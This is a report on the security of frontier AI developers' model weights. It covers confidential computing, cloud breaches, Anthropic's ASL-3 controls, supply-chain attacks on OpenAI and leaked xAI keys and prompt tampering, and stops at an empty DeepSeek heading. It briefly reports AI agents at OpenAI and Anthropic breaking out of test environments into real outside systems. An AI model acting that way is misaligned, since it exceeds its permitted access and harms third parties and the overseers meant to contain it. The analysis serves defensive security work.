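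A developer can store its weights in encrypted form and keep the key in a separate service. When a virtual machine starts, the processor measures the software loaded into it and signs the result, a step called attestation. The key service compares the signed measurement with a list of approved software and releases the key only if they match. An administrator at the cloud company could copy the encrypted file but would not have the key, and could not obtain it by starting altered software.

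This leaves several routes to the weights:

- The approved software has to read the weights in order to run the model. If that software has a flaw, an attacker who exploits it can read them too.
- Someone at the developer decides which software to approve. A corrupt or deceived employee with that power could approve a program that copies the weights.
- Protecting one chip is easier than protecting a cluster. Large models run on many GPUs at once, and Nvidia added encryption to the fast links between its GPUs only with the Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100.
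- A person standing at the server may be able to defeat the encryption.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, a physical attack on the protected environments in Intel and AMD servers. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they built a device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the traffic. They used it to extract secret attestation keys, which let them make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. The attack requires both physical access to the server and administrative control of it, which a data center's operator has by default but few outsiders have. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such attacks.

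Hardware isolation gives strong protection against a cloud administrator working remotely but weaker protection against the people who run the data center, so a developer still has to trust the operator's guards and technicians. Outsiders do not know how many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's machines use it. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for running models this way in 2025, but the design does not show how widely Anthropic applies it.

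### Does a small company get a large company's security?

A startup that rents from Microsoft or Amazon gets some protections that would take it years to build itself, including dozens of guarded sites, vetted technicians to work there and specialists who can find flaws in chips and server firmware. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time on a company-wide program to improve its security, more than six times Anthropic's entire staff of about 5,300 in September 2026. A large provider also sees attacks on many customers and can use what it learns from one to protect another.

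However, most of those engineers were repairing Microsoft's own products. They had good reason to, because state-backed groups broke into the company twice in 2023, and the second intrusion continued into 2024.

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which works for China's interests, began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. It had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's login system uses to mark access tokens as genuine, so it could make its own tokens and get into accounts without passwords. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it work for business and government email too. The group read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

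The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts, investigated the case and concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old. Other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key, and left a mistaken explanation on its website for months. The Board judged that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

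The case counts directly against the argument from better monitoring, because a customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. It had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert, which went off in June. Customers on cheaper plans did not have the logs needed to detect the intrusion.

The other group, Midnight Blizzard, belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023 it guessed the password of an old test account without multi-factor authentication. It used that account to take over a forgotten test application with broad permissions, then used the application to read the email of senior executives and security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed on January 12, 2024. In March it reported that the group had also accessed some of its source code and was trying to use secrets found in the stolen email, including some that customers had sent to Microsoft.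 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

There is no public evidence that either group reached an AI developer's weights, and both mainly took email. Midnight Blizzard got in through neglected accounts in Microsoft's own offices, so its success may be weak evidence about the security of a training cluster. Storm-0558's method is more worrying for OpenAI because it attacked the part of the login system that the provider controls. A customer's password rules and second login steps can't stop a forged token, because the system accepts the token as proof that the user has already logged in. The 2023 key worked for email, but a similar key for cloud storage could open the files of every customer whose storage accepted it. A small company that ran its own servers would have weaker defenses, but it would not be exposed to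 a break-in at a cloud provider that foreign intelligence services already attack for other reasons.

A developer can reduce this dependence by encrypting the weights and requiring attestation before the key service releases the decryption key, so that an attacker cannot read the weights with a forged token alone. Microsoft has since applied the same idea to its own signing keys by moving them into dedicated security hardware that replaces them automatically.

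Whether an AI developer gets a large company's security by renting also depends on the provider. It most plausibly does for buildings and hardware at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. TensorWave, which raised $350 million from investors in June 2026, is now designing sites for OpenAI. OpenAI won't share those sites with other customers, but TensorWave is unlikely to have security staff on the scale of Microsoft's. If TensorWave hosts OpenAI's best models, OpenAI will have to supply much of that security itself or pay TensorWave to build it.

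## What OpenAI and Anthropic secure themselves, and where it has failed

OpenAI and Anthropic have to secure whatever their cloud providers do not, including their staff, laptops, software and permissions. They also choose their own suppliers and contractors. Anthropic has published far more than OpenAI about how it protects model weights. Both companies have had security failures since 2023, most of them through a supplier, a contractor or third-party software. No public evidence shows that an attacker reached the weights in any of these cases.

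### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard covers both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 needed this protection. It applied the standard as a precaution, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

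The security half aims to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers some attackers and excludes others:

| | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and other private groups | Hacktivists, cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
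| States | Broad attacks that do not single out Anthropic | Programs that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees | Those with no access to systems that process the weights | Those who have such access or can request it |

The most surprising exclusion is that of some employees. Anthropic calls them "sophisticated" insiders, but they are defined by their access rather than their skill. ASL-3 is meant to protect against a researcher who takes a bribe only if he does not work with the weights. ASL-3 is therefore a weaker standard than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, even though the two share a number.

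Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that Opus 4 would add little to the harm they could already do. That was plausible for Opus 4 but is less so for its successors. In 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, as "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers". Yet the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's public safety roadmap still lists ASL-3 as the protection for its most powerful models, in a passage dated February. The company promises to keep its protections at least that rigorous but says it cannot guarantee how well they will work against future attackers.

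### Anthropic's main controls

Anthropic said in 2025 that it had added more than 100 controls to meet the standard. One of the most important is two-party control. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who took over one employee's account would still have to deceive or recruit somebody else. The rule also makes theft harder for a lone insider with access to the weights, though the standard does not guarantee protection against such insiders.

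Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, a measure that RAND places at SL4. The first version was preliminary, and the company expected to lower the limit "over time" until a theft would be very difficult to finish before anyone noticed. The exact limit matters because a thief could copy two terabytes in less than six hours at 100 megabytes per second, but Anthropic did not give its figure. Even a loose limit had some value, because the company had to find out where its data was going to set one.

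Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on employees' laptops, which it says blocks "less sophisticated malware". Some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews, and engineers have to sign their changes cryptographically. Partners that run Anthropic's models in their own environments must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders.

### The staff behind them

In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range that its standard anticipated. The same share of the roughly 5,300 people it employed in September 2026 would be about 275. Anthropic has good reason to expand the team as the company grows, because each new employee adds a laptop and a login to protect.

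Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as part of a security push that began in early April 2026. This figure overstates the addition to security, because some of the engineers worked on reliability or privacy, and Anthropic did not say how many. The push took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, and Anthropic disclosed the push on August 31.

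Anthropic explained the push by saying that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. The push cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so data can leave only by approved routes. This is a real improvement, but it implies that until the spring of 2026 at least some clusters let traffic out unless a rule forbade it. Anthropic had announced its limits on outgoing data almost a year earlier, and an outsider who read that 2025 document could easily have assumed that the clusters already blocked outgoing traffic by default.

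By July 2027 Anthropic wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements against attempts to steal its weights or tamper with its training. It keeps parts of the roadmap secret to avoid helping attackers. The company has also built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity would suffer. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". That plan was for systems that answer requests, which RAND also considers easier to isolate than systems that train models.

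### OpenAI's requirements for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's most detailed recent security commitments concern one model, GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed stricter controls for such models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

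OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) explained the network controls in more detail. Programs that run model-written code need stronger isolation from the rest of the system. OpenAI designed the network so that taking over one program or supporting service is not enough for an attacker to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might have flaws, reduced standing permissions, and began using its own models to attack the defenses continuously. These changes followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

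OpenAI accepted delays to make the changes. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). *Path to Astra* also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The release followed on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

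These announcements give no staff numbers or security budget. The closest they come to a spending figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models for dangerous behavior takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a large expense, but most of it goes toward watching what the models do rather than protecting their weights from theft.

The same is true of many of the other controls. Blocking a route to the internet stops both a hacker from sending the weights out and a model from escaping. A sandbox around a model's code, however, does not stop an employee who has permission to copy the weights. OpenAI promised better protection and encryption for the weights but did not say who holds the keys, whether access requires a second person's approval, or which attackers it expects to stop. Its protection may be as good as Anthropic's or better, but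 outsiders cannot compare the two from these announcements.

### A break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to two people quoted in *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star. How OpenAI discovered the intrusion is not public.

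Executives told the staff about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a program on the dangers of future AI, afterwards warned the board in a memo that OpenAI was doing too little to keep China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He said he was fired for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to the dismissal.

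This is the clearest known theft of algorithmic insights from either company. Such insights are hard to protect on a discussion forum, because researchers use it to share ideas, and requiring two-party approval for every message would defeat that purpose.

### Breaches through contractors and suppliers

In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defenses. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group in a private Discord chat got access on the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used his access and guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had stolen from the supplier Mercor.

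Bloomberg published the story on April 21, after the group had shown it screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had used the model regularly since the first day, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's environment. It had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web. Its response does not indicate that its own monitoring had noticed the group, and it does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

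No report suggests that the group copied the weights. The group used a model that was already running, so Anthropic could end the access by closing an account or changing a permission. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random online group could get in, China already had too. China's intelligence services could recruit a contractor, but Lindner offered no evidence that they had. Even if they did, the same kind of access would let them use Mythos, and perhaps train another model on its answers, but not obtain the weights.

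Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It was breached through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. In March 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that stole login details from computers that installed the library. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another group, Lapsus$, then published samples of what it claimed were four terabytes of data taken from Mercor, including source code and database records.

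The reported size of the theft comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group with a reason to exaggerate. How much the thieves learned about Mercor's customers is also uncertain. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) repeats reporting by Wired that the thieves may have obtained the methods behind leading models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. OpenAI kept its projects going and said the breach did not affect its users' data, but it was still checking its proprietary datasets, according to Benzinga. A company that collects training data needs to know what a developer wants its next model to learn, which can be valuable to a competitor. It does not need the developer's weights, and no source reports that Mercor had any.

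### Poisoned software and accidental leaks

OpenAI itself also installed poisoned software twice within about six weeks. In the first case, hackers took over the account of the person who maintains Axios, a widely used programming library, and published two versions containing a backdoor. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). One of the poisoned versions ran in the automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications.

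That process had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. The hackers could have used a copy to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reported on April 10 that the company had found no sign of stolen user data or intellectual property, or of altered software. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their applications by May 8.

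Three days after that deadline, TeamPCP published 84 malicious files in packages belonging to TanStack, a set of free tools for building web applications, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and spread from there to some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI said it identified the activity, hired an outside forensics firm and confirmed that a limited amount of "credential material" (passwords, keys and the like) was stolen. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* adds that OpenAI reported no loss of customer data or intellectual property and replaced the credentials.

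Of all these cases, the TanStack attack looks most like the early stage of a theft of model weights. An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop and finds login details in the company's code can try them on other systems. TeamPCP's malware collected credentials from any machine it infected, and OpenAI seems to have replaced the stolen ones before anyone used them. A group targeting OpenAI specifically might have used them sooner.

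Anthropic has also released information by mistake. Fortune first learned of Mythos from a database that a security lapse had left public. According to the security firm Halborn (2026), Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in the spring of 2026 by accidentally including a file in a public software package. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, notes that this was not a hack but that the code could help future attackers. Claude Code runs on customers' computers and sends requests to a model elsewhere, so its source code does not contain the model's weights.

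### Weak protection or more disclosure?

This record can be read as showing that both companies are poorly protected. The strongest evidence is that they often learned of problems from others. Anthropic issued its statement about the Mythos access in response to a journalist's report. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems during three tests because an outside evaluator's environment had mistakenly been open to the internet. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter that Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and argued that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents.

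Alternatively, OpenAI and Anthropic may look worse because they disclose more. Thousands of companies installed the poisoned LiteLLM, and most have said nothing publicly. OpenAI announced the Axios incident although it had found no damage. Anthropic reviewed old test records and published what it found, which a less careful company would not have done. Both companies also get more press coverage than most developers, so their failures are more likely to be reported even when the companies don't disclose them.

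The way these cases became public only partly supports the second reading. OpenAI could hardly have concealed Axios or TanStack, since it needed every Mac user to install an update. It kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for over a year, until the New York Times reported it, even though the hacker had taken details of its technology. Fortune revealed the open database, and Bloomberg revealed the unauthorized use of Mythos. Anthropic's report on its tests is the best example of voluntary disclosure, but it followed OpenAI's.

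Disclosure therefore probably explains part of the difference between these two companies and developers with cleaner records, especially for 2026, but the failures were still real. Anthropic's statement that its exposure was outgrowing its defenses is also hard to attribute to openness alone, because a company gains little by inventing such a weakness. The record is better evidence of weak security around suppliers and software than around the weights. Whether lapses with suppliers and software predict lapses in protecting the weights is a separate question.

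### Where more money would help

Money spent on securing contractors, suppliers and outside software would address failures that have already happened several times. More guards around the clusters that hold the weights would not have prevented any of these breaches, but they are still worth having against states, whose attacks rarely become public.

A developer could pay to have contractors work inside its own environment instead of the supplier's. It would then control their permissions and could monitor for unusual use itself. In the Mythos case, guessing the model's location should have been useless without permission to open it, so the contractor's account or the supplier's environment presumably allowed more access than the work required. Tighter permissions cost little to buy, but staff have to update them as contractors come and go and their tasks change.

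The risk from poisoned software is cheaper to reduce. A developer can keep its own store of approved packages and wait a week before accepting new versions. That keeps out any poisoned version that other people discover within the week, and the malicious code in LiteLLM was removed within hours of its discovery. But updates also fix security flaws, so someone has to decide which ones cannot wait. OpenAI's signing process needed even stricter controls, because a program that holds a company's certificates has little reason to download new code from the internet while it runs.

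Developers cannot buy better security for their suppliers as easily as for themselves. Mercor had raised $350 million the previous October, so it could presumably have afforded better security. OpenAI and Anthropic can make security a condition of their contracts, as Meta did in effect when it suspended its work, and can divide projects so that no single supplier learns the whole training method. Anthropic has started to do something similar with organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. In August it asked them to commit to using sealed test environments, checking the isolation before each evaluation and using monitoring that can stop a run. It was still writing the equivalent rules for partners who use Mythos 5, the successor to the model that the Discord group had accessed in April.

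## Leaked keys and unauthorized prompt changes at xAI

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company. In 2025 two people published API keys to its private models, and xAI twice reported unauthorized changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user writes. No public evidence shows that anyone reached the model weights. The incidents reveal more about how xAI controlled access inside the company while it was spending billions on computing.

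### Two keys on GitHub

A member of xAI's technical staff left an API key in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitGuardian, a company that scans such sites for exposed keys and passwords, sent the employee an automated alert on March 2, 2025. On April 30, GitGuardian found that the key was still online and working and contacted xAI's security team, which told it to file a report through HackerOne, a service that collects reports of security flaws. The repository disappeared a few hours later, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

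The key gave access to at least 60 private models. They included an unreleased version of Grok called "grok-2.5V", a research model, an internal tool named "tweet-rejector" and a model named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian thought xAI had trained some on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

The second leak came more than four months after GitGuardian's first alert. On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez, a 25-year-old employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), uploaded a script called agent.py, which contained an xAI key, to GitHub. GitGuardian flagged the key. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who had publicized the first leak, emailed Elez, and the repository soon disappeared. Caturegli said the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) published the story on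 July 14. The key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest of which xAI had created four days before the leak.

Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies, but by then he worked for the government and had access to sensitive databases at multiple federal agencies. Neither he nor xAI has publicly explained how he got the key. If he kept it from an earlier job, xAI failed to cancel a former worker's access. If xAI issued it for government work, the company gave an outsider access to far more models than he probably needed.

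### What the keys allowed

Anyone with either key could use the models but not copy their weights, which stayed on xAI's servers. Caturegli saw no indication that the first key gave access to government or user data.

Using the models could still have been valuable. A model trained on SpaceX's internal documents may reveal parts of them if someone asks the right questions. A competitor could also have tested Grok versions before their release, or used their answers for distillation. In its August risk framework, xAI (2025) described distillation as "highly effective in quickly reproducing advanced capabilities" with much less computing power.

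The first key worked for at least 59 days after GitGuardian's alert. A thief who used it to generate 100 tokens a second without interruption would have collected about 510 million tokens, or some 380 million words, by April 30 from models that competitors could not otherwise query. xAI may have had usage limits or alarms that would have stopped this, but it has not publicly described any.

Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, went further, warning that an attacker might alter a model or plant code in xAI's software. Either would take more access than permission to query a model, and she did not explain how the key would provide it. GitGuardian also sells protection against leaked keys, so it has an interest in making them sound dangerous. *xAI leaked API key* (2025), an entry in the cloud security company Wiz's catalog of cloud incidents, lists the first case as research that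 ended in responsible disclosure. But an outside catalog cannot rule out quiet misuse, which only xAI's records would show.

### The controls that failed

Staff at many AI companies publish keys by accident. A company can expect this and limit the damage, but xAI's controls failed in several ways.

Secret scanning is the earliest safeguard. A program on the developer's computer can check each file before upload and block any that contains a key. A company can also search public code for its own keys, the same kind of search GitGuardian ran. An outside company reported both leaks, and nothing suggests that xAI's own scanning had found either key first.

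Short-lived keys would have made the missed alert almost harmless. If the first key had expired after 24 hours, it would have stopped working by March 3 at the latest, though the leak would have continued if the program that used the key also published each replacement. Once the company knows about a leak, it can stop the key from working by cancelling it. Deleting the repository is not enough, because anyone who has already copied the key can keep using it.

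xAI also gave each key too much reach. A script that classifies posts needs access to one model, and a leak of its key should expose only that model. Instead, a single employee's key opened 60 models, including ones apparently built for two other companies. The July key was nearly as broad, more than two months after the first leak had become public.

The remaining failure was in how xAI handled outside reports. GitGuardian sent its first alert to the person who had made the mistake, and apparently nobody else at xAI learned of it. Automatically copying the alert to the security team could have shortened the response by two months. When GitGuardian contacted that team, xAI referred GitGuardian to another reporting channel, although the team seems to have acted on the message anyway.

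A security researcher had complained about xAI's handling of reports before either leak. In late 2024 he reported several ways to manipulate Grok into leaking information, and xAI closed all the reports as "Informational", meaning it did not treat them as flaws it had to fix. Willison quotes the researcher's account in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* and concludes that xAI did not seem to be taking the problem seriously.

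### Changes to Grok's instructions

A new system prompt can change a chatbot's answers to everyone immediately, without retraining, which makes the prompt easy to improve but also to abuse.

In February 2025, Grok briefly censored certain sources in its answers. According to The Decoder, xAI blamed an unauthorized prompt change by an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. So at that time, one person could change what Grok told the public without the company's approval.

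The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific answer on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. It added that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not disclose who made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes.

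xAI promised three measures, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

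Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a suspicious change, as long as the published text matches the one Grok is running. The promised checks matter more, because they could stop a change before it takes effect, but xAI did not describe them. A July 2025 letter to xAI, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, asked which checks the company had enacted.

Another failure prompted that letter. On July 7, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok bot, and Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized, removed the old code it blamed and rebuilt the system, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Unlike in February and May, the company did not call the change unauthorized. The episode suggests that reviewing the prompt alone is not enough, since other code can also alter a chatbot's instructions.

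The unauthorized prompt changes were a failure of integrity, which in security means that only authorized people can change a system, and only in approved ways. They were also an insider problem, because the people who could make them already had access to xAI's systems. They were not a failure of secrecy, since no outsider stole anything and xAI responded by making the prompts public.

If one employee acting alone can bypass the review of a prompt, he might also be able to bypass the approval needed to read the model weights. But this is far from certain. Engineers edit prompts often and under time pressure, so a company may guard them loosely while restricting the weights to a few people. xAI has not published how many of its employees can read Grok's weights.

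Weight theft would also be much harder to detect than a prompt change. Users on X noticed the May change within hours because Grok's answers were bizarre. Copying the weights would not change the model's behavior, so xAI could catch an employee doing it only through its own monitoring.

### Money, computers and the merger with SpaceX

xAI's weak controls in 2025 are hard to explain by a lack of money. The company took over X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX took over the combined company on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing. It later operated under the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. Tunguz (2026), an investor who analyzed SpaceX's first filing, gives the AI business 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion, which includes advertising on X, and capital spending of $12.7 billion.

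That spending is about $35 million a day. If a security engineer costs $350,000 a year, one day's spending would have paid for 100 engineers for a year. Only a few of them would have been needed to introduce short-lived keys and narrower permissions. A more likely explanation than a lack of money is that xAI was growing faster than it could develop internal rules, and that its managers prioritized speed.

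SpaceX's AI business lost about $6.4 billion in 2025, an operating margin of minus 199 percent. SpaceX as a whole lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). To pay for security, xAI's parent depends more on investors and new income from its data centers than DeepMind's parent, which can draw on large profits.

Much of that income comes from a competitor. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity at xAI's Colossus sites, although either side can end the arrangement earlier. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI business's 2025 revenue. The deal gives SpaceX a strong commercial reason to guard the buildings, because it could lose its biggest AI customer if Claude's weights were stolen there. SpaceX has a weaker incentive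 to protect the systems that only Grok's developers use.

Like Google, xAI has its own data centers, which gives it more control than renting would. But it also has to do security work that Microsoft or Amazon does for its competitors, and it has less experience than those two companies in hosting other companies' secrets.

The mergers both help and hurt security. SpaceX builds rockets and satellites for the US government, so it presumably employs people who are used to dealing with foreign spies, and Grok's developers may be able to draw on them. But size has the same disadvantages here as at Google, and X alone gives attackers many reasons to break in. SpaceX warned investors that xAI faces regulatory risks around privacy and security, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). This warning is about what regulators might do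 to xAI, so it is little help in judging how well the company protects Grok's weights.

### What xAI promises about security

xAI's risk frameworks contain its most specific public statements on the subject. xAI (2025) published a first draft in February 2025 and planned to update it within three months, but the update took six. xAI issued another edition in December 2025 to comply with California's law on frontier AI. The current one, from xAI (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026.

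| Edition | Attackers | xAI's statement about its security |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | "A motivated non-state actor" | It intends to have standards sufficient to keep such an attacker from stealing Grok |
| August 2025 | The same | It has standards sufficient to protect "critical model information" |
| December 2025 | The same | As in August; measures include encrypted weights, access according to job role and real-time monitoring of transfers |
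| June 2026 | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others | It will maintain a "Security Goal" that names these attackers; it bases its standards on NIST 800-171, with SOC 2 Type II evaluations |

The claim in the August edition came about five weeks after Elez published his key. The leak does not directly contradict the claim, because the key did not expose the weights. But the same edition says that xAI takes measures against large-scale distillation, and a working key to 52 models would give someone the access needed to attempt it.

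The June 2026 edition covers more attackers but makes a weaker claim. xAI now says only that it will keep a document naming the attackers its measures are designed to protect against, and review it at least once a year. It no longer describes its standards as sufficient to stop anyone. As written, this goal is broader than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which leaves out some states and insiders, but Anthropic explains which controls it relies on. xAI's framework does not mention requiring a second person to approve access to the weights or limiting outgoing data, the two measures that would most slow down an insider.

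The outside standards are a useful addition because they cover permissions and the cancellation of old access, which should help prevent problems like those of 2025. NIST 800-171 is a set of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. It suits xAI, which announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million the day after Elez's leak. In a SOC 2 Type II evaluation, an independent auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Neither deals specifically with model weights, and basing standards on NIST 800-171 is a looser commitment than complying with all of it.

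### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026 a security researcher discovered that Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, was copying users' entire code repositories, including passwords and access keys, to xAI's cloud storage. In one case it sent more than 5 gigabytes when it needed about 190 kilobytes to answer the request (Money.bg, *Изкуственият интелект на Мъск е изпращал поверителни данни в облачно хранилище*). A user who had started the tool in his home directory reported that it uploaded his password database, documents and photos (Willison 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*).

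xAI switched the uploads off on its servers, and a day later the researcher confirmed that they had stopped. Musk promised to delete everything that the tool had uploaded, though he said that keeping some data helps with fixing errors. The company said it cared deeply about privacy, and it published the tool's source code within days. This was a much faster response than the one to the first leaked key. While the uploads lasted, however, xAI was collecting other companies' keys on a large scale, and anyone who broke into its storage could have used them.

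In November 2026 the security firm Claroc reported that anyone could access 35,578 Grok-built apps without a login. At least 24 belonged to employees of xAI's successor company and X. Those apps exposed a map of 594 sales accounts and an advertising proposal, marked confidential, to a US federal agency, according to Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets*. The reported material did not include model weights.

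The apps' addresses contained random words with up to about 275 billion possible combinations, so guessing one was impractical. But Grok put the words before the site's name, grok.me, which made them part of the name that a browser looks up. Some services record these lookups in searchable databases, and Claroc searched those for addresses ending in grok.me. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* notes that Google puts the random part after the site's name, which keeps it out of these databases.

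xAI had made a similar mistake in August 2025, when search engines indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations that users had shared by link, as Fortune (2025) reported. In both cases, people could easily have believed that only those who received the link would see the material.

The company disputes Claroc's claims. Grok's account on X called the coverage incorrect and said that apps stay private until their creator chooses to publish them and confirms a warning, according to Semana's *Expertos advierten comportamientos inusuales en Grok*. Claroc's co-founder Asaf Aprozper tested the publishing steps and found that "Anyone with the link" was already selected, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data*. He also acknowledged that several competing tools create web addresses that outsiders can find in the same way.

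Claroc sent its first report on November 8 and had received no direct reply when it published its findings two days later. xAI took down its employees' 24 apps after Claroc tagged Musk on X and journalists asked for comment, but it left other customers' apps online. Eighteen months after the first key leak became public, outsiders still seemed to get a quicker response from xAI by complaining in public than by reporting a problem privately.

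## DeepSeek's exposed database

In January 2025 DeepSeek left a database containing users' conversations on the internet without a password, so anyone who found its address could read it. By contrast, outsiders needed a leaked key to reach xAI's private models. Wiz discovered the DeepSeek database and published an account of it on January 29, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous.

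### From discovery to repair

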